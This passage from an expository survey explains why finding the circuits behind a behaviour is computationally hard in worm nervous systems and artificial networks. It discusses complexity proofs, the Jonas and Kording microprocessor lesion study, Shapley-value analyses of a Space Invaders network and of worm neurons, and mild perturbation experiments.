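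A counter with n binary digits, built to their recipe, needs n² + 8n − 7 neurons. With 14 digits, it needs 301 neurons, one fewer than the worm has, and starts over after 16,384 steps. With 100 digits, it needs 10,793 neurons and starts over after about 1.3 × 10^30 steps. At one step per millisecond, that full count would take about 40 billion billion years. Building the circuit and watching it run would be no quicker than simulating it at that speed.

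The counter lets a small circuit work through a very long list of cases. A 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false meets a list of conditions. The formulas in Sharma and Srivastava's proof alternate between "there is" and "for every". An example is "there is a value of x₃ such that, for every value of x₂, there is a value of x₁ for which x₃ is true and x₁ differs from x₂". This is true because one can make x₃ true and then set x₁ to the opposite of x₂. If one had to choose x₁ before knowing x₂, it would be false. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

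In the circuit for this formula, the counter's three digits stand for x₃, x₂ and x₁, with 1 for true. Other neurons test the conditions at each number. At 101, the conditions hold with x₂ false, and two neurons that excite each other stay active to record this. At 110, the conditions also hold with x₂ true, and because the pair is still active, the output neuron fires. Whenever x₃ changes, inhibition switches the pair off, so that results for different values of x₃ aren't combined. Longer formulas need more such stages, but the output neuron still fires if and only if the formula is true.

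All of this depends on loops, which let the same few neurons take part in exponentially many steps. Without loops, activity would pass through the circuit once, and a computer could finish after calculating each neuron's value in turn.

The proof also depends on the network having no deadline for producing the behaviour. Animals usually respond within seconds. At one step per millisecond, ten seconds are 10,000 steps, and simulating 302 neurons with six connections each for that long takes fewer than 20 million additions. With such a deadline, checking a candidate sufficient circuit is quick, so the search for one is in NP again. The search can still be NP-hard, because Ramaswamy's circuits need only a few steps to produce the behaviour.

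The counter also needs perfectly reliable neurons. If either of the two neurons that make up the last digit misses a spike, both stay silent from then on. Real neurons often miss spikes, so a nervous system is unlikely to keep a count this long. The proof is more relevant to artificial networks with loops, which can run without errors for as long as computing power is available.

### From one neuron to sufficient circuits

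Sharma and Srivastava use the output-neuron problem to show that four of Ramaswamy's six questions are PSPACE-hard. These four questions are about sufficient circuits of a given size, minimal sufficient circuits, minimum sufficient circuits and single vital neurons.

They call a set of neurons sufficient if silencing all the others makes no difference to whether the output neuron ever fires. The set always includes the input and output neurons. If the output neuron never fires in the full circuit, these two are sufficient, since it also never fires when all the others are silenced. If it does fire, a sufficient circuit must also include the one neuron that connects to it. The smallest sufficient circuit therefore has two neurons if the output neuron never fires and at least three if it does. Anyone who could quickly find the smallest sufficient circuit could thus quickly predict whether the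 output neuron ever fires.

The same goes for vital neurons, leaving aside the input and output neurons. If the output neuron fires, the neuron that connects to it is vital, and otherwise no neuron is.

Accepting a somewhat larger circuit doesn't make the problem easier. Suppose a method always finds a sufficient circuit at most ten times the minimum size in a network of 1,000 neurons. If it returns more than 20 neurons, the minimum must be more than two, so the output neuron fires. If it returns 20 or fewer, a computer can check whether the output neuron fires by simulating all of their states, of which there are at most roughly one million. Either way, the approximate method has solved the hard problem of determining whether the output neuron fires. The argument works for any permitted factor that grows like the logarithm of the number of neurons, which is about ten for 1,000 neurons.

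These arguments rely entirely on the difficulty of telling circuits that produce the behaviour from circuits that never do. An experimenter who has seen the behaviour already knows which kind of circuit it is, and so knows immediately that two neurons are not enough and that the neuron that connects to the output neuron is vital. Sharma and Srivastava therefore don't show that finding the smallest circuit behind an *observed* behaviour is PSPACE-hard. The problem is still NP-hard, because in Ramaswamy's circuits the behaviour always occurs when every neuron is active.

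### Networks without loops

Many artificial networks have no loops, so predicting their output takes one short calculation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that finding circuits in them can still be hard. It covers *multi-layer perceptrons*, networks whose neurons form layers, with activity passing only from earlier layers to later ones. These perceptrons also make up a large part of today's language models. Adolfi and colleagues regard Ramaswamy's circuits as too abstract to be informative about artificial networks, but the connection with cliques extends easily to them.

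The five-vertex graph from the previous section, which has five edges and one triangle, can be turned into a network of twelve neurons. The input neuron drives one neuron per vertex. There is also one neuron per edge, which fires only if both of its vertex neurons fire. The output neuron fires if at least three edge neurons do. A sufficient circuit of eight neurons has six besides the input and output. At least three of these must be edge neurons, so at most three can be vertex neurons. Three vertices have three edges among them only if they form a triangle, so the only such circuit uses vertices 1, 2 and 3.

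The same recipe turns any search for a clique into a search for a sufficient circuit in a network with only two layers between input and output, so the problem remains hard even in shallow networks. Looking only for small circuits doesn't remove the difficulty either. The circuit's size depends only on the clique's size, so the limit that follows from FPT ≠ W[1] applies here too.

Adolfi and colleagues define many other queries for different uses of a circuit. The table gives the main ones for a single input. "Intractable" means no polynomial-time algorithm answers the query for every network unless P = NP.

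| Query | What someone wants to know | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Which k neurons reproduce the output on their own? | Intractable, even in shallow networks |
| Necessary circuit | Which neurons belong to every sufficient circuit? | Intractable, even in shallow networks |
| Ablation | Which k neurons change the output when silenced? | Intractable, even in shallow networks |
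| Patching | Which k neurons change the output when overwritten with their values from another input? | Intractable, even in shallow networks |
| Robustness | Does the output survive silencing any k neurons? | Intractable in general, fast if only a small group of neurons is in question |
| Quasi-minimal circuit or patch | Which set works and contains one neuron known to be needed? | Fast |
| Gnostic neurons | Which neurons respond more to examples of a concept than to other examples? | Fast |

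The ablation query is intractable because the circuit Ramaswamy built out of people and committees also has no loops. Patching is no easier, since a neuron's value on the other input may be zero, and overwriting a neuron with zero silences it. Robustness is the ablation query with the yes and no answers swapped. If only h neurons are in question, 2^h runs are enough to answer it, however large the rest of the network is. Yavuz did this with 4,096 runs for each group of twelve neurons.

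Deciding whether a neuron is necessary can be as hard as deciding whether a 3-SAT formula has no solution. One can build a network from the formula with a neuron for each variable, which stands for "true" when active and "false" when silenced. A second layer has a neuron for each condition in the formula, which fires if the condition holds. The output neuron fires if all the condition neurons fire or if a separate bypass neuron does. A sufficient circuit without the bypass exists only if silencing some choice of variable neurons meets every condition, so the bypass is necessary exactly when the formula has no solution.

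The last query in the table is fast because it only requires running the network on the examples and comparing each neuron's values. But a neuron can respond to a concept without affecting the output, as Venkatesh and colleagues showed with a unit whose connections had zero strength.

#### Accepting an imperfect answer

A method that always came within ten neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit might satisfy a user, but it could also be used to tell whether a graph has a clique of a required size. In the network built from the graph, one can replace each vertex neuron with a chain of eleven. If there is no such clique, getting enough edge neurons to fire takes at least one more vertex, and so at least eleven more neurons. That exceeds the method's margin of ten, so the size of the circuit it finds would always show whether the clique exists. The same argument works for any fixed number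 of extra neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues report that other kinds of approximation also fail for many of their queries. One is a method that gets within whatever percentage of the optimum the user chooses, taking longer for smaller percentages. Ruling this out still leaves open the possibility of a fast method that never returns more than twice the necessary number of neurons.

They also rule out methods that always finish quickly and are wrong in only a small number of cases, where "small" means that the number of failures grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The number of possible networks grows exponentially, so a method that failed on one network in a million would fail on too many to meet this definition, even though it would be extremely useful.

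### Faithful on the tested inputs or on all of them

So far, a circuit has only had to match the network on one input. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit *local* if it matches the network on a finite set of known inputs, and *global* if it matches on every possible input. The difference matters because people usually want an explanation to hold for untested inputs.

A circuit can pass many tests without being global. For example, a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs might have a neuron that changes the output for exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible input patterns. A circuit without this neuron would match the network on all the other patterns, and testing it on 10,000 random patterns would have about a 1% chance of revealing the error.

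In this small example, one could find the exceptional pattern by reading the neuron's weights, but that can be intractable in a network with more layers. The 3-SAT network is an example if its variables are inputs and its bypass neuron fires when one extra input is on. A circuit that keeps the bypass neuron and drops all the condition neurons then differs from the network only when the extra input is off and the variables meet every condition. The circuit is therefore global exactly when the formula has no solution. Checking whether even one proposed circuit is global can be as hard as proving that a 3-SAT formula has no solution, whereas checking a local circuit takes one run per input.

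Finding a global circuit requires a search as well as this check, since the question is whether there is a circuit that gives the same output as the network for every input. This question alternates between "there is" and "for every", like the formulas in Sharma and Srivastava's proof, but has only two parts. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Adolfi and colleagues show that some queries are among the hardest in this class.

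Anyone can translate an NP problem into a 3-SAT formula and give it to existing solver software, which often works well on large formulas from engineering. Nobody knows how to translate the hardest Σ₂ᵖ problems into a single formula without making it exponentially long. Adolfi and colleagues recommend working out which queries are in NP, because those have better-understood methods.

They also use the gap between local and global circuits to explain "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified version of a network matches it on familiar inputs but fails on others. Computational complexity is only part of the explanation. In the example with 20 inputs, the circuit fails because nobody tried the right pattern, although a computer could try them all in seconds. Complexity theory explains why no fast method can replace exhaustive checking for every large network.

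#### Proving a match over a range

A circuit can be shown to match the network on a whole range of inputs, which is more than a few tests can establish but less than a guarantee for all possible inputs. Suppose a circuit omits a neuron whose value stays between 0 and 1 for all inputs in some range, and whose connection to the output has a strength of 0.1. Omitting it changes the output by at most 0.1. If the output would have to shift by 0.5 to change the network's answer, the circuit gives the same answer as the network for every input in the range, even if there are infinitely many.

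For a deeper network, one can calculate the range of values each neuron in the first layer can take, use these ranges to bound the second layer, and so on. This is fast, but the bounds can be too loose. Suppose two neurons always have the same value as each other, between 0 and 1, and one excites the output with strength 1 while the other inhibits it with strength 1. Their effects cancel exactly, but a calculation that treats them separately can only bound their combined effect between −1 and 1. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges gives tighter bounds, but the number of ranges can grow exponentially.

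An experimenter could use this calculation while removing neurons one at a time, dropping a neuron only if the calculation proves that the remaining circuit still matches the full network. The resulting circuit is guaranteed to match over the whole range of inputs, but the guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside that range. The circuit may also be larger than necessary, because the experimenter keeps a neuron whenever the calculation is inconclusive.

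### Are trained networks like the worst case?

Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis on the grounds that researchers know little about the interpretability problems they will face. Worst-case analysis is a good place to start because it shows which queries are tractable without further assumptions. Adolfi and colleagues also suggest, based on experiments, that the worst-case results capture a lower bound on real-world complexity.

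The cited experiments found that current search methods often disagree with one another and return circuits that don't behave like the full model. This could be because the problems are hard in practice or because the methods are bad. An NP-hardness proof gives no lower bound for any particular network, or for the kinds of network that training tends to produce.

Biology has examples of easy circuits. Sharma and Srivastava cite two studies of the fruit fly. In one, suppressing a single pair of neurons eliminated certain feeding behaviours, and in the other, inactivating a similarly small set eliminated the fly's aversion to bitter taste. The experimenters didn't need a method that works on every possible circuit. But published successes are a biased sample, because a search that finds no small vital set is less likely to be published.

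The fast queries can also help a developer change a network's answer to one input, given a second input that produces the desired answer. Overwriting all the neurons with their values from the second input gives that answer, and overwriting none doesn't, so the binary search that finds Ramaswamy's quasi-minimal circuits works here too. For a million neurons, about 20 runs are enough to find a patch that works and one neuron it depends on. That could be enough to correct an error or choose a target for closer study. Most of the patch may be superfluous, though, so it explains little about how the network arrived at its answer.

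### Prediction and explanation in the two fields

*Trading places*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, treats these barriers as a problem for both neuroscience and machine learning. It starts from the claim that the two fields have been adopting each other's aims. Neuroscientists increasingly build models to predict neural activity and rank them by how well they predict it, as on the Brain-Score platform. Machine learning researchers, who used to care mainly about prediction, now use methods such as silencing and stimulation to look for the circuits that produce a model's predictions.

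According to the essay, prediction can't replace explanation. L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, raises dopamine levels and relieves symptoms, but it can also cause headaches. A program could use the headaches to predict that the Parkinson's symptoms will improve. But treating the headaches with a painkiller doesn't change the drug's benefit, because the headaches didn't cause it. On this view, a causal explanation has to include predictions that still hold when someone intervenes. Revealing the mechanism also requires measuring and manipulating the parts.

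A local circuit can match the network on every tested input because of a regularity that holds only among those inputs. Researchers would find this out when the inputs changed.

The essay then argues that looking inside the system faces "insurmountable" complexity barriers, because comprehensive understanding takes exponentially many interventions in the worst case, and even approximate understanding is intractable. The proofs support a somewhat weaker claim, because they don't show how many real circuits are this hard. And in artificial networks, the limit is on computing time rather than the number of interventions.

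The Transmitter is more persuasive about problems that would remain even with unlimited computing power. Researchers often conclude that neurons are responsible for a function if silencing or stimulating them changes it. Work on artificial networks has shown that such interventions can lead them to attribute a function to the wrong part of the network. Yavuz's capital-city neurons, for example, seemed to matter only because zeroing them removed a constant. Researchers have also changed a network's output in a specific way by editing connections outside the part that localisation had identified. A faster search for circuits wouldn't correct either mistake, because the experimenter would still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct result.

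Summaries of neural activity can mislead in a similar way. Neuroscientists often compress the activity of many neurons into a few numbers that preserve most of the variation. In artificial networks, such a summary can describe the model's behaviour well on its training data but fail on other kinds of data. According to the essay, neuroscientists have known for nearly a decade that their tools can fail on even modestly complex computing circuits, and they still use them largely because nobody has devised better ones.

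## Removing parts one at a time: a microprocessor and a game-playing network

One way to check an experimental method is to try it on a machine that engineers already understand. Jonas and Kording did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers such as the Commodore 64. The chip has 3,510 transistors, switches that pass or block current depending on the signal they receive. A team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced every connection and written a simulator accurate enough to run old video games.

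Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start, meaning that the simulated system drew the game's first frame. They disabled a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. Forcing it off might have given different results.

Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when disabled, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. These figures add up to 3,511, but the chip has 3,510 transistors, so one of the figures must be slightly off.

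### A transistor for Donkey Kong

The 186 transistors belong to simple circuits that any program can use, such as the *full adder*, which adds two binary digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that these transistors are specific to one game, or that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose a transistor matters only when a sum produces a carry in the last column. If Donkey Kong adds two large numbers before its first frame and the other games don't, disabling the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. The result depends on what Donkey Kong does while starting up and shows little about what the transistor does.

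Which transistors look specific also depends on which games the experimenter tests. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong and Pitfall would have counted as specific to Donkey Kong if Pitfall had not been tested. Testing a fourth game would probably remove some of the 186 transistors from the list.

The 1,565 transistors whose removal made no difference may still be in use. Some may matter only after the first frame. Others may have a backup, like units B and C in the three-unit circuit, where the behaviour needs A and either B or C. Testing every pair of transistors would take 6,158,295 more experiments per game.

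Jonas and Kording also tried methods that only record activity. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five they show is directly involved in setting the brightness. When they summarised the activity of all the transistors in six signals, some closely followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. The clock and this switching are real parts of how the chip works, but finding them doesn't show how it decodes an instruction or adds two numbers.

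Better control of the task would have helped. If the processor repeated a single operation, such as addition, a transistor whose loss spoiled the sum would have to be in the adder or in something the adder depends on. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation this way, because even a simple task involves attention, perception and movement. Knowing what to look for would also have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly argues that the study had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs.

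Removing larger parts can lead to better conclusions. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a 2014 essay by Brown, describes a hypothetical researcher with a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. All the computers with a faulty picture have damaged video cards. The researcher correctly concludes that the picture depends on the card, but still doesn't know how the card produces it.

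*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which Jonas and Kording's study helped to inspire, requires a short description that preserves what matters about the system, so a stored copy of the whole simulation doesn't qualify. Predicting the effect of every removal isn't enough, because the simulator can already do that.

### How far a chip resembles a brain

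Jonas and Kording list many differences between the chip and brains. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than transistors do. Brains have more redundancy, and other regions can take over from damaged ones. They argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. This is convincing for redundancy and recovery, since both can hide the importance of a removed part. But they also acknowledge that large mammalian brains have much more specialised parts than the chip, and specialisation makes single removals easier to interpret.

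In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from a 2026 book, Brette objects more generally to comparing brains with computers. A user can load any program into a computer, but nobody can rewrite a brain's connections at will, and evolution does not set them one by one to meet a goal. Brette doesn't discuss the microprocessor study, but the objection applies to it. The chip's designers needed general-purpose transistors because the chip had to run any program. Brains did not evolve under that constraint, so an animal could have neurons that serve only one behaviour, even though the chip has no transistors specific to Donkey Kong. The study still shows that removing a part and seeing one behaviour fail is not enough to tell whether the part is specialised or general-purpose.

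Another objection, from Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, is that a computer tends either to crash or to run, whereas brain damage often changes behaviour subtly. Benster cites a study in which Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly every neuron in young zebrafish as the fish swam against a simulated current, then destroyed small groups of neurons with a laser. The effects varied widely, and destroying one area that seemed important for swimming made the fish swim more often. Part of this contrast comes from Jonas and Kording's choice of readout, since they could have counted wrong pixels instead of checking for a first frame. The increase in swimming is not easy to interpret either.

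Benster also points out that Jonas and Kording never stimulated small groups of transistors. By setting the inputs of a few transistors and reading the output, an experimenter could identify each logic gate, then each adder, then the larger circuits built from them. A one-digit binary adder has three inputs, so it has only eight settings to test. An adder for two eight-digit binary numbers and a carry has 131,072, but the experimenter can skip most of them after discovering that it consists of eight one-digit adders. Benster notes that nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules in this way.

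### A network that plays one game

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) removed parts one at a time from a network that avoids two of these objections. The network was developed only to play Space Invaders, and they measured the effect of each removal on its score. An evolutionary algorithm built the network by repeatedly adding, removing and changing neurons and connections, and keeping the versions that scored best.

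The finished network has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve neurons receive a compressed version of two frames of the game, and six others each represent an action. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people.

Fakhar and Hilgetag first silenced each neuron and cut each connection, one at a time. They ran 512 trials per removal and averaged the score over 16 games in each trial, for a total of 573,440 games across all 70 parts. Silencing input neuron −1 or −9 lowered the score most. Silencing neuron 4 or −5 raised it, and silencing neuron 0 had little effect.

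Neuron 0 has a connection to itself, and cutting this loop did more damage than cutting any other connection. Yet silencing neuron 0, which removes the loop along with the neuron's ten other connections, did almost no harm.

The explanation is that neuron 0 stands for "do nothing". Input neuron −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it:

| Connection from −4 to 0 | Loop from 0 to 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
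| intact | intact | plays normally |
| intact | cut | keeps choosing "do nothing" |
| cut | intact | plays normally |
| cut | cut | plays normally |

The network needs the loop only because it has the connection from −4. In a similar effect in animals, the *Sprague effect*, first described in cats, a second lesion partly or fully restores a behaviour that an earlier lesion disrupted. One theory is that the second lesion removes inhibition from a competing region. Removing one part at a time cannot reveal such an effect, because it appears only when two parts are missing together.

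### Averaging over all orders

To take combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. All units start silent and become active one at a time in some order. Each unit's contribution is the change in performance when it becomes active, and its Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible orders.

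Write v(S) for the performance when only the units in the set S are active. With n units there are n! orders, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and the Shapley value of unit i is

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all the orders, S is the set of units that come before i in each order, and S ∪ {i} is that set with i added.

For the behaviour that needs A and either B or C, there are six orders. In each, exactly one unit switches the behaviour on:

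| Order of activation | Unit that switches the behaviour on |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A therefore scores 4/6, and B and C score 1/6 each. Silencing one unit at a time would have given a loss of 1 for A and 0 for both B and C.

The scores add up to the difference in performance between the intact system and the system with every unit silenced. Interchangeable units get equal scores, and a unit that never changes performance gets zero. If performance is the sum of two measures, each unit's score is the sum of its scores on those measures. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total has all four properties.

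#### Where the two rankings disagree

| Part | Removed on its own | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | little effect | highest of all neurons |
| Neurons −1 and −9 | largest losses | lower than neuron 0 |
| Neuron −4 | no marked improvement | negative |
| Loop from 0 to 0 | largest loss of all connections | highest of all connections |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | little effect | strongly negative |

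The loop and the connection from −4 are enough to explain the negative score. Suppose normal play counts as 1 and doing nothing counts as 0. With both parts cut, the network plays normally, so the result is 1. Restoring the connection first lowers the result to 0, and then restoring the loop raises it back to 1. In the opposite order, neither changes the result. Averaging each part's effect over the two orders gives the connection a Shapley value of −1/2 and the loop +1/2.

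The loop explains the connections' scores better than it explains neuron 0's score. Silencing neuron 0 always removes both the loop and the connection from −4, so the neuron's high score has to come from combinations in which other neurons are also silent. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace its importance to the loop but do not identify those combinations.

They conclude that removing parts one at a time gives biased results. Another reading is that single removals and Shapley values measure different things. Silencing neuron 0 in the intact network does very little, and a single removal correctly shows this. The Shapley value gives that experiment a weight of only 1/19, because there are 19 neurons and each is equally likely to take any position in the order of removal. In about half of the orders, at least half of the other neurons are already silent when a given neuron is removed, which never happens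 in normal play. A negative score also doesn't mean that removing the part will help, since cutting the connection from −4 changed almost nothing.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations between neurons. The removals that changed these most also tended to lower the score most, but the changes had no clear relation to the Shapley values. An experimenter who recorded activity but made only single removals would not have discovered that their ranking disagreed with the Shapley values, and might have trusted it more because the two measurements agreed.

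### Estimating the scores from a sample

The exact Shapley value depends on every combination. The formula can be rewritten as a sum over sets instead of orders. If S contains s units, i comes immediately after exactly those units in s! × (n − s − 1)! of the n! orders, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) has the weight

s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

This is never zero, and the sets with and without i together make up all 2^n combinations, so the performance under every combination affects the score. If the performance under one combination is unknown and could have any value, the score could too. Calculating the score therefore requires 524,288 measurements for the 19 neurons and about 2.3 × 10^15 for the 51 connections.

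Most combinations have a tiny weight, so a random sample can give a good estimate. The experimenter draws m orders at random, activates the units in each order and averages each unit's contributions. One order gives a contribution for every unit. The typical error, called the *standard error*, is

σ / √m

where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's contribution from one order to another. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders.

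In the three-unit circuit, A contributes 1 in two-thirds of the orders and 0 in the rest, so σ is about 0.47. The standard error of its estimated score of 0.67 is about 0.05 with 100 orders and about 0.005 with 10,000. B has a true score of 0.17, and its standard error with 100 orders is about 0.04, which is large relative to the score.

Scores tend to be smaller in larger systems, and smaller scores take more tests to estimate. If all 302 neurons of the worm mattered equally for a yes-or-no behaviour, each would score about 0.0033. Estimating that score with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 30,000 orders of activating the neurons. Activating them one by one in each order would take about 9 million tests in total.

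If silencing more neurons never restores the behaviour, far fewer tests are enough. Each order then has exactly one neuron that switches the behaviour on, and binary search can find it in at most nine tests. The total is about 270,000 tests, or three days at one per second. Without this assumption, binary search could miss other points in the order where the behaviour appears or disappears.

Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 random orders, which gave about 70,000 different combinations for the neurons and connections together. They ran 16 games with each, for a total of about 1.1 million, only twice as many as the single removals took. Chance differences between games add to the error, but averaging over more orders reduces that error too. They report that larger samples gave consistent scores, but warn that other systems may need more orders.

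### Genes and neurons with missing combinations

A simulated network can play a million games, but experiments on living things usually test only some of the possible combinations of perturbations. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) fitted a statistical model to the tested combinations, used it to predict the results of the others, and calculated Shapley values from the measured and predicted results together.

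Kaufman and colleagues first analyzed five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light. Five genes allow 32 combinations of knockouts, and the laboratory had measured survival for 21 of them. Kaufman and colleagues checked the model by predicting survival for each measured combination from the others, and the predictions accounted for about 80% of the variation. Two genes, *RAD18* and *REV3*, had the highest scores.

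Kaufman and colleagues also wrote the results as a sum of terms, like the one-line expression for the three-unit circuit, and kept only the most important terms. Every remaining term contained *RAD18*, so the simplified formula predicts that knocking out *RAD18* removes all the protection these genes provide. Some terms contained *RAD18* and one other gene but not *REV3*. Since *REV3* encodes an enzyme that copies damaged DNA, they suggested that another enzyme could also do this.

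The second system was the worm's sense of smell and taste. In 1991, Bargmann and Horvitz published experiments in which they destroyed pairs of sensory neurons with a laser and counted how often worms reached an attractive chemical rather than a control spot. Eight pairs allow 256 combinations, and the data covered 31 of them. The model accounted for 65% to 80% of the variation, depending on the chemical.

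The pair called ASE scored highest for all four chemicals, which agrees with what Bargmann and Horvitz had concluded. The pair called ASH had a negative score, meaning that on average worms found the chemicals more easily without it. Other experiments support this by showing that ASH helps worms avoid toxic substances.

The exact scores are less certain, since 225 of the 256 values are predictions. Kaufman and colleagues argue that prediction errors tend to cancel in the average, but this works only if the model doesn't systematically predict too high or too low. Checking the model against measured combinations cannot rule out such a bias for combinations unlike those measured, such as worms that have lost most of the eight pairs. Such cases matter because half of each pair's Shapley value comes from combinations where at least four of the seven other pairs are missing. Kaufman and colleagues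 acknowledge that biologists can usually disable only a limited number of parts at once.

### Different circuits with the same scores

Suppose one behaviour needs both X and Y, and another needs only one of them, either X or Y. The unit that comes second in the order switches on the behaviour that needs both, and the unit that comes first switches on the other. X and Y score 1/2 each for both behaviours, even though silencing X abolishes the behaviour that needs both units and leaves the other intact.

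The three-unit circuit shows how the scores lose this information. Its loss was a + bc − abc, where each letter is 1 when its unit is silent and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the units in it. A gets all of the first term and a third of the last, for a score of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. B gets half of the second term and a third of the last, for a score of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Many different sets of terms give the same scores, so the scores don't determine the interactions.

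Positive and negative contributions can also cancel. If a behaviour occurs when exactly one of X and Y is active, both units score zero, although switching either one always changes the outcome.

Both studies therefore also calculate interactions between pairs. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the strongest interaction between the loop on neuron 0 and the connection from −4. They used only 100 orders per pair, which makes the standard error about three times larger than with 1,000. They also chose the cut-off for a notable interaction arbitrarily.

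Even a correct list of interactions does not give the mechanism. To find out why the network froze, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the neurons' activity during a game. Neuron −1 normally drives neuron 4, which represents one of the actions the network chooses most. Without the loop, neuron 0 became overactive and overrode neuron 4 when the input from neuron −1 faded. The Shapley values helped narrow the search to a few neurons, but explaining the freezing took recordings and knowledge of the wiring.

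The scores also depend on how the experimenter silences a unit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for studying artificial networks, describes Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley, which identifies important neurons by setting them to zero. Such a method could give a high score to a neuron that supplies only a constant, the same problem that Yavuz found with the capital-city neurons. Averaging over more combinations would make the score more precise but would not correct it.

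Each new task needs new measurements, because v(S) is the performance on one task. In the worm, the scores of most neuron pairs changed from one chemical to another. Worms depended on more of the pairs to find serotonin than to find the other chemicals. The scores for chlorine were quite different from those for biotin and cAMP, although Bargmann and Horvitz had thought that worms process all three in much the same way.

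## Small perturbations of the worm's nervous system

The worms in Bargmann and Horvitz's experiments had permanently lost whole pairs of sensory neurons. An experimenter can also change a neuron's activity slightly for a fraction of a second. Such a *mild perturbation* leaves the nervous system near its ordinary activity. Destroying a neuron can push the neurons connected to it into states that never occur in a healthy worm, and their activity in those states may reveal little about what they normally do. Mild perturbations also resemble the changes a nervous system makes itself when it strengthens or weakens a connection. Partly for this reason, Lee, Chen and Daniels (2022), in *Discovering sparse control strategies in neural activity*, prefer them to destroying neurons or holding their activity at a fixed level.

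A small perturbation needs a graded readout rather than a yes-or-no one, because a slight change rarely stops a behaviour. The readout could be the worm's speed or the activity of another neuron. The experiment then measures a slope, which is how much the readout changes per unit change in a neuron's activity from its starting value. The slope may be different when the worm is in another state.

### What each order costs

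Write xᵢ for the change in unit i. If the response is smooth, one can expand it in powers of these changes:

response = r₀ + Σ gᵢxᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

Here r₀ is the response without any perturbation, and each gᵢ is a slope. The second sum runs over all pairs, and it also pairs each unit with itself, because the response can curve as a single unit changes. Later terms multiply three or more changes together. For the worm's 302 neurons, the number of terms grows quickly with the order:

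| Order | Number of terms | Effect of making every change ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | 10 times smaller |
| 2 | 45,753 | 100 times smaller |
| 3 | 4,636,304 | 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | 353,518,180 | 10,000 times smaller |

There are 45,451 second-order terms for pairs of different neurons and 302 for the curvature of single neurons. The number of terms at any fixed order grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. When perturbations are mild, high-order terms are too small to matter, so the number of combinations to consider does not grow exponentially.

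The perturbation must also be small in total, not just in each neuron. If all 302 neurons change by 0.01 and every coefficient is 1, the first-order terms add up to about 3.0 and the second-order terms to about 4.6, even though each second-order term is a hundred times smaller than each first-order term.

Small effects are also harder to measure. To make the standard error of the average readout half as large as the effect gx of a single change, the experimenter needs

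T = (2σ / gx)²

trials, where σ is the readout's standard deviation from trial to trial. With σ and g both equal to 1 and a change of 0.1, that is 400 trials. The second-order effect hx² is only 0.01 if h is also 1, so it takes at least 40,000 trials. Halving the perturbation quadruples the number of trials for a slope and multiplies the number for an interaction by sixteen. An experimenter who wants to measure interactions therefore has a strong incentive to use larger perturbations, which are also the ones most likely to bring in terms of higher order.

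### A threshold outside the tested range

Take a system with two inputs and the rule

output = x₁ + 10 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The second part is zero until the inputs add up to more than 1. If an experimenter keeps both inputs below 0.4, their sum stays below 0.8 and the second part stays at zero. They will measure a slope of 1 for x₁, a slope of 0 for x₂, and no interaction of any order, so the second input will seem to have no effect.

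The pair (0.8, 0.8) is a *novel input*, meaning one outside the range the experiments covered. The local model predicts an output of 0.8, but the system gives 0.8 + 10 × 0.6 = 6.8. More trials with small inputs would not have revealed this error, because the local model is exactly right for all of them. If the rule had 1,000 in place of 10, every experiment in the tested range would give the same result, but the output at (0.8, 0.8) would be 600.8. Unless the experimenter assumes something about the form of the systems, two systems that agree on every mild perturbation can therefore differ by any amount elsewhere.

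One such assumption is a limit on how sharply the response can bend. If the curvature along a line never exceeds M, a prediction from the slope alone is off by at most Md²/2 at distance d from the starting state. With M = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the error is at most 0.16. The system with the threshold breaks this assumption because its response has a sharp corner. Mild perturbations cannot show whether the limit holds far from the starting state, so that evidence must come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how individual neurons work.

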